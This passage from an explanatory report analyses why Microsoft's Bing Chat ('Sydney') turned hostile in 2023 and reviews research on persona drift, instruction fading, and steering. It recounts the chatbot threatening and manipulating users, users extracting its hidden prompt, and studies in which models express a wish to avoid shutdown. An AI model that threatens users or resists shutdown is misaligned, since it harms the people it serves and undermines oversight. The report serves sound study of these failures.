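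Outsiders can no longer give the original model its original instructions and hold a long conversation with no filters. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (Milička and Bednářová, 2026), a study from Charles University in Prague, notes that the versions of OpenAI's models behind the original Sydney are no longer available, and that OpenAI probably never offered them to outside developers.

### Sydney in later models

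By the spring of 2023, the web pages that developers collected as training text included Roose's transcript, hundreds of posts quoting the chatbot's outbursts, and a great deal of commentary. Other companies' models learned about Sydney from this text, including how it was supposed to sound.

In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern recalled a prediction from the time of the original episode that Sydney would now be "hidden inside any future model" trained on text from the web, and that "to a language model, Sydney is now as real as President Biden". An example came in the summer of 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, including a "base" version that had learned to continue text but had not gone through the later training that turns such a model into a polite assistant. On 2 August a Twitter user showed that the base version could play Sydney, complete with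 a rant about Kevin Roose.

Gwern did not find this surprising, because Meta had gathered so much web text that it must have included many of the Sydney conversations, a model of that size can memorise material from few examples, and no later training had hidden the character. Gwern also noted that much of the original text existed only as screenshots, which a text-only model can't process, and expected Meta's next generation of models, which would be trained on images, to learn even more about Sydney.

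A base model will imitate almost anyone if the prompt sets up the part. Writing like Sydney on request shows knowledge of the character, much as a novelist may know how a blackmailer talks. Gwern suspected that the commercial chatbots also contained the character, but that drawing it out would take so much coaxing that people would blame the prompt. That may be true, but it is very hard to test, because failing to find Sydney in such a model would fit the theory as well as finding it.

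Roose described a different effect, which did not depend on anyone asking for Sydney. He wrote in the New York Times on 30 August 2024 that chatbots from other companies gave unflattering answers about him, and he attributed this to his reporting on the episode. Many people had criticised his article online, and that is probably enough to explain the answers, since chatbots draw on what people have written about him.

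The most systematic study of what became of the Sydney character is the Prague study. Milička and Bednářová had twelve models from five companies write children's fables about pairs of animals, many of them as hidden metaphors for the relationship between humans and AI. Each model wrote under three conditions: with no system prompt, with the full instructions that had leaked from Bing in February 2023, and with the single line "You are Sydney". The third condition matters most here because the line doesn't describe Sydney, so anything distinctive in the resulting fables has to come from what the model already associates with the name.

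The original instructions mostly produced shorter stories and more refusals, and did not bring the old chatbot back. Claude 3 Opus, from the AI company Anthropic, declined nearly half of these requests, and OpenAI's GPT-4o declined about a fifth. Anthropic's newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote that it was Claude, not Sydney, but still wrote the fable.

Some models picked up a trace of Sydney's style when given only the name. In a story by Claude 4.5 Sonnet about a turtle and a hedgehog, one animal imagines admitting, "I don't know. I'm confused. I'm afraid. I made a mistake." The study gave this passage as an example of the short, parallel sentences typical of Sydney, but had not yet counted how often the pattern appeared in each condition. Many chatbots also write this way without being prompted to. The 4,536 texts are better suited to finding Sydney's prose style than its hostility, because a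 bedtime story gives a model little occasion to threaten anyone.

A more serious question is whether stories about a badly behaved AI can change how a model acts when nobody has mentioned them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this directly with models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned). The researchers trained some models on extra invented documents in which AI systems behaved badly, some on extra documents in which they behaved well, and others on data with discussion of AI filtered out. They then gave each model choices in which the bad option was tempting, for example because it would let an AI avoid being shut down. The training data about AI changed how often the models chose the bad option, and adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones.

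These were small base models, and the documents were not Sydney transcripts. A few hundred pages of Sydney are also a tiny part of a large model's training data. But the result makes it credible that Bing Chat's published outbursts slightly influenced later systems, beyond teaching them to imitate Sydney. If so, releasing the chatbot publicly had a drawback that a private trial would have avoided, because the conversations from which Microsoft learned of the failure also became training material for everyone else.

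## Explanations of why Bing Chat turned hostile

Microsoft wrote briefly in a blog post that long sessions confused the model and that it copied its users' tone. Outsiders proposed other causes: hurried training, the model's size, and hidden instructions and search results that gave it a role to play. More than one of these explanations can be right, because some address what triggered a particular outburst and others address why the model was so easy to provoke, when people had been baiting ChatGPT for months with much less effect.

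### Confusion in long sessions

After 20 turns, what Microsoft called the "recent conversation history" could hold several topics, some of them unfinished, and the model had to identify which one the latest message belonged to. Mikhail Parakhin, who answered many users' complaints on Twitter, thought the main problem was that people changed the subject while the model kept "trying to continue previous conversation". He wrote that a second model could have detected changes of topic, but it would have used computing capacity that Microsoft needed for people on the waiting list.

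He also wrote that most conversations lasted one to three turns, and that drift in long ones was "something we only uncovered recently". This is plausible, since a team that mostly sees such short conversations has little chance to learn what happens at turn 20.

Roose's conversation fits this account fairly well. Bing's replies about films and programming languages drifted back to love. The search for rakes, which added a good deal of new text to the model's context, interrupted the declarations of love for a while.

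But confusion explains off-topic replies better than hostility. A model that loses track of a conversation might answer an old question or repeat itself, and Microsoft did report repetition. Losing track wouldn't obviously lead it to threaten anyone, unless the part of the conversation it returned to was already hostile. If length were the whole explanation, a cap of five turns should have ended the hostility almost completely, and each increase in the cap should have brought some of it back. The first few turns should also have been free of hostility, but they weren't.

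### How an argument feeds itself

One possible explanation is that Bing Chat continued arguments the way they often continue in its training text. Suppose a user asks when the town library closes, and the chatbot answers six o'clock. The user replies that the sign on the door lists eight. The chatbot insists that it has checked and the answer is six, and the user responds that they are standing in front of the sign. The model now has to continue a text in which two speakers have contradicted each other twice. In the novels and comment threads it learned from, a retort like "Then you need your eyes tested" quite often comes next.

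Once the model has written an insult, the text it is continuing includes that insult as the chatbot's own words. A second insult would then fit the chatbot's character slightly better than a sudden apology. Each hostile reply therefore makes another more likely, even if the user stays calm.

Microsoft blamed the tone of people's questions, which would not explain this example, because the user was never rude. Parakhin's explanation on Twitter was broader and probably better. He wrote that the model was continuing a pattern: "someone is arguing, most likely it will continue". He advised refreshing the page.

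He also wrote that Bing had a "tagging issue" and that the model was confused about who had said what. Some users wrote rude or odd statements for several turns, until the model lost track of the speakers and, in his words, "it starts predicting what user would say next instead of replying". An insult from Bing would then be the model's guess at the angry user's next message.

OpenAI staff had seen the same behavior outside Bing, which gives this explanation some support. Dave Willner, then OpenAI's head of trust and safety, recalled in 2023 that GPT-4 "had a tendency to be a bit of a mirror" when it first came out of training. It could encourage a person who was considering self-harm.

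A calculation with invented numbers shows what this account predicts about a cap on session length. Suppose a reply has a 2 percent chance of being hostile after a calm reply and an 80 percent chance after a hostile one. Thirty messages in one session then produce 2.4 hostile replies on average. Splitting them into six sessions of five reduces the average to about 1.4, because each new session ends any run of hostile replies. The cap therefore removes a little under half of the hostile replies, but it doesn't change the 2 percent chance that a hostile reply follows a calm one. If hostility didn't carry over from one reply to the next, splitting the session would make no difference.

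### Whether Microsoft skipped a stage of training

In a February 2023 comment on Evan Hubinger's LessWrong post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, Gwern suggested that Microsoft had released a GPT-4 model without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training that made ChatGPT polite. In RLHF, people pick the better of two replies, many times over, and a second program learns from their choices to score new replies. The language model then writes many replies, and the training adjusts it towards those that score well.

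A quicker method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect sample conversations and train the model to predict them, much as it earlier learned to predict text from the web. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had used only this method, perhaps with dialogues from its older chatbots.

Training on sample conversations and RLHF should differ most in their effects after a conversation has gone wrong. Sample conversations contain few scenes in which the assistant has just insulted somebody, so the model gets little training in how to recover. Errors build up as each odd reply takes the conversation further from the training examples. With RLHF, the model makes its own mistakes during training and raters mark them down. Gwern thought this was why ChatGPT tended to recover from bad patterns while Bing Chat's behaviour got worse.

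He had several other pieces of evidence:

- Bing Chat repeated itself heavily. Models that have only learned to predict text often do this, and human raters dislike it, so RLHF tends to remove it.
- Microsoft had little time. ChatGPT had been out for about ten weeks when Bing Chat launched, and OpenAI had been working on this kind of training for years. Gwern conceded that Microsoft had seen the new model the previous summer, which would have given it closer to six months.
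- Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering, described the safety work at the launch. She mentioned fine-tuning, classifiers and thousands of simulated conversations, but said nothing about human ratings of the model's replies.
- On 1 March, when a user asked what distinguished the new chat tones, Parakhin's list included "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Gwern took this as a sign that RLHF was new to the product.

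None of this evidence is strong on its own. As another commenter pointed out to him, many researchers also use "fine-tuning" to refer to RLHF, and Parakhin's remark would make just as much sense if Microsoft had been using RLHF all along. Willison wrote in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* that the theory matched some of his own suspicions, but this is only the agreement of a well-informed outsider.

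Gwern considered the matter settled in June, when the Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's warning to Microsoft. That warning is the best evidence for undertraining in general. But the Journal's wording, as quoted by HKCERT, a computer-security centre in Hong Kong, was "without training it more". This could refer to training other than RLHF, or to more of the training Microsoft had already done.

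Charles Duhigg contradicted the theory in a December 2023 New Yorker article that drew heavily on Microsoft executives. He wrote that Microsoft had fine-tuned its version of GPT-4 with RLHF. Hundreds of workers had asked the model questions, including borderline ones about sex, and chosen the better of two answers, hundreds of thousands of times in all. Microsoft had then added hidden instructions and set copies of the model to provoke one another over millions of exchanges.

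The article describes all this before the Bing launch but doesn't date the ratings. Gwern said he could not reconcile this account with Bing Chat's behavior. He suspected that the executives had described work done after February as if it came before, though he acknowledged that Microsoft might have used RLHF so badly that nobody noticed.

Microsoft may well have used RLHF before the launch without training the model to stay calm in an argument. This middle position seems to fit more of the evidence than either of these explanations. In the New Yorker's account, workers rated single answers to risky questions. Comparing answers about condoms would have taught the model some tact on that subject, but very little about how to respond to a user who insists that it is 2023. The position is also consistent with GPT-4's history. OpenAI finished the model's initial training in August 2022 and then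 refined its behavior for about six months, so Microsoft's early copy could have contained some of the refinement or none.

RLHF could even have caused part of the problem. One LessWrong commenter suggested that the developers had used it to give Bing Chat a livelier character than ChatGPT's and had chosen the traits badly. That would explain the emojis and the talk of feelings, which a model that was simply unfinished would have been less likely to produce so consistently.

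If the training was at fault, a cap on chat length would make hostile replies less frequent but leave the model's tendency to produce them. Raising the cap would be risky until the model had further training, and fairly safe afterwards. Parakhin's remark of 1 March suggests that Bing may have been running differently trained models within a month of the launch, so a drop in hostile replies that spring would not be evidence against this explanation.

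### Whether the size of the model made it harder to correct

Besides faulting the fine-tuning, Hubinger offered a "scary hypothesis" that Bing Chat ran on a larger model than ChatGPT and that failures of this kind are harder to remove from larger models. In support, he cited *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), a study he co-authored, by Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic.

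Perez and colleagues wanted to test models for many traits without paying people to write all the questions, so they had language models write 154 sets of them. Human checkers found the questions relevant and agreed with 90 to 100 percent of the labels that marked which answer showed the trait. The researchers put the questions to models of different sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, and with different amounts of RLHF. Some questions asked whether the model would accept being shut down or having its goals changed. Others tested whether the model would repeat the views of a user who described their politics before asking for its opinion.

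Larger models more often expressed a wish to keep their goals and acquire resources, and more often agreed with the user. More RLHF did not reliably help, and it made the answers to some questions worse, including those about avoiding shutdown. The effects in models without RLHF were moderate. Gwern estimated from the charts that the largest of these models sided with the user about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. He estimated that the two largest chose self-preservation about 60 percent of the time and the smaller ones close to 50 percent.

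The study supports Hubinger's hypothesis only indirectly, because it measured models' answers to short questions, such as whether they would resist shutdown, rather than hostility in conversation. GPT-4 reportedly has 1.7 trillion parameters, according to The New Yorker, more than 30 times as many as the largest model in the study, so applying the trend to Bing Chat means extrapolating far beyond the models tested. Another commenter objected that the same study found large models eager to agree with users, while Bing Chat was famous for refusing to. Gwern replied that Bing Chat was polite and cooperative until an argument started. This is true of most of the published conversations, but it does not explain why Bing Chat stopped being agreeable so quickly.

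The model that OpenAI released in March is a more serious problem for the hypothesis. It was also GPT-4, but it did not become notorious for attacking its users. If it was the same size as Bing's model, then size did not prevent OpenAI from training the hostility out. Size may still have slowed that training, which would matter to a company in a hurry. Neither company has confirmed the size of either version.

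Hubinger's hypothesis predicts much the same about the cap as the weak-training explanation does. But under Hubinger's hypothesis, further training should have helped less than Microsoft hoped, and each larger model Microsoft adopted should have needed restrictions for longer.

### Secret rules and a search engine full of Sydney

Bing Chat's hidden instructions described a character that had to keep its name and rules secret. When a user announced that he knew the name and had published the rules, the model had to continue what looked like a scene between someone with a secret and the person exposing it. Fiction contains many such scenes, and the character with the secret usually reacts badly.

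Bing Chat's replies showed signs of being influenced by the wording of its instructions. One LessWrong commenter noticed that it called its instructions "confidential and permanent" even when their permanence was irrelevant to the question. Another suspected that the rules' repetitive format encouraged repetitive replies, and that orders to resist manipulation encouraged aggression. A third claimed that Microsoft had deliberately trained the chatbot to be sharp with people who tried prompt injection. Gwern replied that nobody outside Microsoft knew how it had trained the chatbot, and nobody has since produced evidence that the hostility was deliberate.

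People also disagreed about how much of the instructions had leaked. A Microsoft spokesperson had confirmed the leaked rules, but Parakhin told the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that the real prompt "would have some few-shots", meaning sample exchanges for the model to imitate. A LessWrong user later got Bing Chat to print what appeared to be one by asking for it in encoded form. The leaked rules were probably genuine but incomplete. The missing part could matter a good deal, because a model copies the tone of an example more readily than it follows a description of how to behave.

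Search results could make the hostility worse, because popular tweets about Sydney reached Bing's index almost at once. *Bing Unbound* gives an example in which Bing Chat threatened a user who had tweeted about extracting its instructions, saying it would ruin "your chances of getting a job or a degree". Gwern noticed that Bing had begun to retrieve his comments about it, and warned that its replies after 16 February were no longer a fair test of anyone's theory.

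A cap on turns would do little to fix this problem, since a single message can bring in a page of hostile text. Rewriting the instructions and keeping stories about the chatbot out of its search results should help. If those changes worked, Microsoft could have raised the cap with little risk.

### What the short conversations rule out

The conversations that became hostile within a few turns are the best available test of what triggered the hostility. The table also includes Deepa Gupta's complaint from India because it came before there was any press coverage to read, although the length of that conversation is unknown.

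| Conversation | A long session? | An argument under way? | Text about the chatbot from the web? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Avatar* showtimes | No, about eight turns | Yes, though the user was civil | Unlikely; the subject was a film |
| mirobin | No | Barely; a challenge about prompt injection | Yes, a news article |
| Marvin von Hagen | No, one message | No, but a loaded question | Yes, his own tweets |
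| Matt O'Brien | No, a handful of questions | Yes, over its mistakes | Probably, press reports of its errors |
| Deepa Gupta | Unknown | Yes, after a comparison with a robot | No; none existed yet |

Conversation length doesn't explain every case, as the turn counts already suggested. The chatbot could also turn hostile without reading web text about itself, as it did in the Indian replies that Fortune (2023) reported, and without an argument, since it threatened von Hagen in reply to his first message. The cases are consistent only if several things could trigger the hostility, and either an argument or a hostile article was enough.

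Ben Thompson's attempts to reproduce the stories support the same conclusion, though less firmly. He wrote in Stratechery that "simply using the same prompts" never seemed to work, and that he finally succeeded by following up on a tweet of von Hagen's. The prompt was evidently only part of what produced the behavior. Other possible causes are the search results, chance in the model's wording, or, as Thompson guessed, one of Microsoft's frequent updates.

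These cases can't separate the effect of weak training from that of the model's size, because either would make the model easier to provoke by any route. Gupta's complaint would help only if someone established which model wrote the replies. Parakhin said the first Sydney ran on an older model that Microsoft had developed with the chipmaker Nvidia, and that the product had reached OpenAI's model by "gradual iterations", but he didn't say when the switch happened.

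The most plausible explanation is that the model had too little training in staying calm, so an argument or a page about itself could push it into a hostile role, which it then kept up because it was continuing its own text. Long sessions gave it more chances to turn hostile and more time to get worse. The evidence for these explanations is uneven. The claims about session length and self-reinforcing arguments come from insiders who could see the logs but also had a product to defend. The claim of insufficient training comes from anonymous sources in one newspaper. Gwern inferred that Microsoft skipped RLHF altogether, which conflicts with a magazine article that names the method used. The claim that the model's size played a role is an extrapolation that its author offered tentatively.

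### What Microsoft would have to publish

Most of the remaining disagreements are about facts in Microsoft's possession. Four kinds of record would settle much of the dispute:

- **The training history of the February model.** A dated list of what the model had been through by 7 February would decide between Gwern and the New Yorker. It would need to include what the raters saw, since ratings of single answers and ratings of long quarrels teach different things.
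- **The complete hidden instructions, version by version.** The sample exchanges matter most. If one of them showed an emotional, emoji-laden assistant, part of the mystery would disappear.
- **The rate of hostile replies at each turn.** A rate that climbed steadily even in friendly conversations would favour length. One that jumped after the first disagreement would favour the self-feeding argument. If hostile first replies clustered on searches about Bing, the web results would be to blame.
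- **Replays of the published conversations.** Microsoft could run them again on the original model, first with the name and the secrecy rules removed, then with the search results left out, and then with a better-trained version of the model in its place.

Testing these explanations would not require Microsoft to release private conversations. Totals would be enough to calculate the hostility rates, and users have already published the conversations worth replaying. Testing whether the model's size mattered would be harder, because someone would have to give a smaller model the same training and instructions and compare the two. OpenAI would probably have to supply the smaller model.

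## Controlled experiments on long conversations and chatbot character

Nobody outside Microsoft could rerun the February 2023 model, so the controlled experiments relevant to its failure used other models. They can test the assumption behind a cap on turns, that a chatbot behaves well early in a conversation and worse later, whatever the topic.

### Instructions that fade within eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, made two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy played the user and the other the assistant, each with its own system prompt. In one example, the user's prompt called for lots of joy and the assistant's was "Always reply in French." To see whether the assistant was still following its prompt at a given round, the researchers replaced the user's message in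 that round with a test question, such as what it would do in London as a tourist. A short program checked whether the answer was in French. The researchers wrote 100 system prompts for which a program could check the assistant's compliance, so the scores did not depend on anyone's judgment.

On average across 200 conversations, Meta's Llama 2 70B followed its instructions less and less as the conversation went on. It also gradually began following the instructions given to the copy it was talking to, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages. GPT-3.5 drifted as well. This resembles what Microsoft said about Bing Chat copying its users' tone, but the instructions in the test concerned things like languages, answer formats and memorised facts, and the test did not measure hostility.

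The researchers suspected that the cause lay in attention, the weight a model gives each earlier word when choosing the next one. In one component of a smaller Llama model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply at the next turn. Li and colleagues could show only that attention and obedience fell together, so they called the connection a hypothesis. A method that boosted the weight on the system prompt balanced obedience and general performance better than two rival methods, one of which repeated the prompt. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites later work by Robinette and colleagues, which found that instruction-following declined with length in several kinds of model.

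In Bing Chat, this effect would have weakened both the rules meant to keep it polite and the secrecy rules that some people blamed for its hostility, so the hypothesis doesn't clearly predict a more hostile chatbot.

### Why more text can bring out rare behavior

Training can make a behavior rare without removing it. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) treated a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. They proved that if the bad source has any share of the mixture, however small, and its sentences differ enough from those of the good source, some prompt exists that makes the whole model behave almost as badly as the bad source. They cited Roose's reporting as an example of a chatbot manipulating its user.

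The proof treats each sentence of the prompt as evidence about which source the text comes from. If α is the bad source's initial share and β measures how strongly an average sentence from the bad source identifies it, then a prompt of (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences is enough, where ε is how far the model's behavior may fall short of the bad source's. This length depends on α only through its logarithm, so making a behavior much rarer adds little protection. If β is 5, bringing out a behavior that is a thousand times rarer takes fewer than two extra sentences.

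The researchers estimated from experiments on Llama models that log 1/α is 18 to 30 and β is 5 to 20. With the lowest value of each, the odds of the bad source start at about 1 in 66 million, and every sentence typical of it multiplies them by about 150. After four such sentences, the bad source is the more likely one. In the team's test on Llama 2 13B, the model similarly lost its agreeable manner after roughly three sentences, and a standard system prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

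Wolf and colleagues noted that limits on prompt length "may serve as guardrails in theory", because it takes a longer prompt to make a better-behaved model misbehave. But the effect depends on the amount of text, and a single message can hold four sentences, so a five-turn limit would be a weak guardrail against someone trying to provoke the chatbot.

Their theorem about conversations is more encouraging. A well-behaved reply counts as evidence for the good source, so the user needs extra text to outweigh the model's earlier polite replies. The same reasoning suggests that a hostile reply makes another more likely, which fits the 2023 account of self-reinforcing arguments.

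These results show that a harmful prompt exists, but they don't predict that a long chat will go wrong by itself. Fifty turns about gardening, for example, contain few sentences typical of the bad source. The results also assume the mixture. The researchers had no way to extract the bad source from a real model, so they used a copy they had trained to misbehave.

### Errors that begin at the second turn

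In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues at Microsoft and Salesforce studied ordinary tasks that a user explains bit by bit. They split 600 tasks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60, which takes five hours. If the user mentioned the melting last, a model that had answered too early would have said three hours and would now have to correct itself.

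The study covered 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, models scored 39 percent lower when they received a task in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Rewording the tasks explains little of this drop, because models that got all the pieces in a single message kept 95 percent of their original score. Reliability fell the most. A model's best attempts were only 16 percent worse, but the gap between its best and worst attempts more than doubled. Models tended to answer too soon and then build on the wrong answer, much as Bing Chat kept insisting that the year was 2022 in the *Avatar* dispute.

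Performance fell as soon as a task took two turns. In a smaller test with two OpenAI models, Laban and colleagues split 31 tasks into two to eight pieces, and the number of pieces made little difference. A five-turn cap would therefore do little to prevent this failure. The researchers still advised users to start again when a conversation goes badly, after asking the model to gather everything they have told it into one message. Bing's cap made users start again, but they had to gather the information themselves. Repeating all the user's earlier messages at every turn recovered only 15 to 20 percent of the lost performance.

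Not every task suffered. When two models translated a document a couple of sentences at a time, they did about as well as when they had the whole text, because they could finish each part separately.

The simulated user was a small language model, and most of the tasks had answers that a program could score. The researchers expected real conversations to go worse than their simulations. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the explanation. They attribute the loss to a gap between what the user means and how the model interprets it, and report a remedy that significantly reduced the loss. Neither study measured whether models insulted users.

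Real conversations can also go wrong within a few turns. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) drew on WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and selected ones of two to five turns in which the first reply was acceptable but a later one broke the study's requirements for good behavior. All of these would have fit within Microsoft's first cap. Because the study selected for this failure, the sample doesn't show how common it is.

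### Finding a character trait inside a model

Other research measures a model's character from its activations as well as its replies. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes text. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) looked for patterns in these numbers that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

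To find the pattern for a trait, researchers write some instructions that encourage it and others that encourage its opposite. They ask the model the same questions under both sets of instructions and record its activations. *Persona Matters* (2026), which followed Chen's procedure, used 20 questions per trait and kept only the answers that a second model scored at least 50 out of 100 both for making sense and for showing the intended trait. It then averaged the activations for each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, which describes how the activations change when the trait appears.

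Suppose a model's internal state were just two numbers, which averaged (2, 5) in rude answers and (2, 1) in polite ones. The difference, called a direction, is (0, 4), so rudeness shows up only in the second number. A developer could monitor a conversation by flagging any rise in that number, and could steer the model by lowering it as the model wrote, which changes the reply without retraining. Real models have thousands of numbers per layer, but the arithmetic is the same. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested this kind of steering on 50 behaviors, from personality traits to imitations of public figures, by adding each behavior's direction at one layer of a small Llama model.

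Developers can also use these directions to detect shifts in character caused by further training, as Chen and colleagues showed. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) took seven directions from a model before such training and tracked the model's position along them at every checkpoint. A similar check on Bing's model could in principle have shown a tendency to hostility before the launch, if someone had looked for that trait.

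### Which conversations pull a model out of character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied the idea to whole characters. Three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, played 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. The researchers collected 1,200 answers for each role and used them to compute a direction for it. The biggest difference among the roles was how closely each resembled the helpful assistant that the models normally play. The researchers defined the "Assistant Axis" as the assistant's average activations minus the average for the other roles. In Gemma, the traits furthest from the assistant included petty, zealous and romantic, which could also describe Sydney.

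They then tracked the models' positions on this axis during conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their usual character during coding and writing help, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This happened in all three models, regardless of which of three other models played the user.

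Four kinds of message tended to cause the drift:

- pressing the model to reflect on its own workings
- demanding that it describe what its experiences feel like
- asking for writing in a particular voice
- confiding something painful

In one of the examples, the model was accused of "still performing the 'I'm constrained by my training' routine". Roose's questions about rules and a shadow self were similar.

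The latest message mattered more than the earlier conversation. Its content accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent in how far the model moved from its previous reply. The effects of the latest message and the earlier conversation can't be fully separated, because people write their messages in response to what came before. Still, the result helps explain why a request for help buying a rake briefly stopped Bing Chat's declarations of love. Lu and colleagues saw a similar recovery when they told Qwen to play a broker of inside information. It gave unethical advice at first, but several practical questions moved it back towards the assistant persona, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts.

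A model that has left its usual character does not always behave badly. Qwen answered harmful questions more often the further it had moved from the assistant character on the previous turn, but the correlation was moderate. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Drift probably made Bing Chat's hostility possible without determining which character would appear.

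*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) links such drift to the writer nostalgebraist's argument that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character, so a model fills the gaps with patterns from its training. Lu's results give this some support. When the researchers pushed base models along the axis towards the assistant, the models increasingly described themselves in terms that suited therapists and consultants. The character seems to draw on helpful people in the training text, and training then holds the model near it only loosely.

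None of the three models was among the most capable of its time. The conversations were simulated, although people checked that the transcripts read naturally. A single direction may also miss parts of a character that the model stores in another way.

### Whether length or content matters more

Comparing conversations of equal length but different content can separate the effect of length from that of content. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ContextEcho* with a real programming session of 1,242 turns. At 12 points in the session, they asked the model unrelated personal questions, such as which programming language it liked best. They asked the same questions after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure. In one example, the model chose Python after the real session but said after the filler that it had no preference.

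The researchers scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like an assistant. Of 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The difference often appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily from there. The filler was just as long, so length alone can't explain the difference. A liking for Python is harmless, though, and these scores don't measure hostility.

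*Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared matched conversations in which a user grew steadily more distressed, with and without delusional beliefs. Without the delusions, models intervened to protect the user more often as the conversation went on, but the delusions disrupted this pattern. When open models validated what a delusional user had said, 73 to 81 percent of those replies were unsafe, compared with 28 to 38 percent in the matched conversations without delusions.

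Other evidence suggests that length matters more. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) analysed 449 sessions with voice assistants for the care of older adults, counting departures from the assistant's task as drift. In five of the six kinds of session, drift was rare at the start and most frequent in the later middle. The drift rate also varied widely by kind of session, peaking at 30 percent in check-ins about memory and thinking but never passing 6 percent when people were exploring their past. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, found that safe replies became less common the longer an adversarial user persisted, even as the user's messages grew milder.

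OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in ChatGPT in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). It said that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly mention a crisis line when a user first brings up suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI gave no failure rates, so its statement confirms the problem but doesn't show how quickly it develops.

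The matched comparisons suggest that content is the main cause. Length adds to the risk largely because a longer conversation can hold more of the content that causes trouble, including the model's own earlier replies. Fading attention to the system prompt may also contribute. An explanation based on content also fits Bing Chat's short hostile conversations better than one based on length alone.

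### Whether any method acts on the cause

Lu and colleagues also tried to keep models in character by adjusting their activations directly, a method they named activation capping. It sets a minimum for the activations' position along the Assistant Axis. If the minimum is 3 and a reply drops to 1, the method adds 2 along the axis, and it leaves a reply at 4 unchanged. It replaces the activations h with h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0), where v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it and τ is the minimum.

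The researchers set the minimum at roughly the assistant's typical position and applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it with prompts that told a model to play a character likely to help with something harmful. These prompts had worked 65 to 89 percent of the time across the three models. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent in Qwen and Llama and did not lower their scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

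They also replayed whole conversations with the same user messages. In one, Llama had originally told an increasingly attached user, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before", and later endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it gently suggested contact with other people and treated the later messages as signs of serious distress. Because the user's messages were fixed in advance, the replay can't show how a real person would have responded to the better replies.

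This method comes closer to the cause than deleting a bad reply does, but it only contains the problem, because the same model drifts again if a developer switches the method off. Ding and colleagues found that an even simpler measure, inserting one short exchange that reminded the model of its role, restored the assistant's manner in nearly all the models they measured. Their controls suggest that much of the effect came from the interruption itself, regardless of its content. *AI Psychosis* (2026) likewise reported that intervening during a conversation could reduce the build-up of delusion-related language.

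Further training is a better candidate for correction because it changes the model itself. Chen and colleagues proposed steering a model during training to prevent unwanted shifts in character. OpenAI retrained its models with help from mental health experts and estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that the latest ones stayed over 95 percent reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. OpenAI's later changes, described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), improved safe responses in long conversations by 50 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates for those gains, so it is unclear how many failures remained.

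The 2026 changes also included short notes that carry safety warnings from one conversation to the next, because a request can look harmless without the earlier signs of danger. Clearing a conversation removes the text that made a chatbot hostile, but also anything the user had said that should make it careful.

Methods that plausibly address the cause therefore exist, and OpenAI uses some of them in a very widely used product, but nobody has shown that they would have fixed Bing Chat. Most of the safety tests looked for models that give in too easily, by helping with something harmful or by agreeing with a person who is losing touch with reality. In the *Avatar* dispute, Bing Chat refused to give in even though the user was right.

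## Whether capping conversations corrected the failure

If long conversations were the only thing that made Bing Chat hostile, Microsoft's cap of 17 February 2023 removed the cause and was a corrective action. If length only gave other causes more chances to work, the cap was containment, and a lasting repair had to come from something else Microsoft changed. Five questions help to decide between these:

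- Did the hostility stop in ordinary use?
- Did it stay away when Microsoft relaxed the limit?
- Did Microsoft find the cause and remove it?
- Did later versions of the product stay free of it?
- How much usefulness did people lose?

The hostility nearly stopped in ordinary use, but a ban on awkward subjects could have had the same effect without changing the model. Later versions did less well, with Copilot producing outbursts in February 2024. Usefulness is on the list because refusing every request would also stop a chatbot from insulting anyone, without repairing it.

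### When a cap helps: an illustrative calculation

Suppose a user sends 30 messages, either in one session or in six sessions of five. All the rates below are invented.

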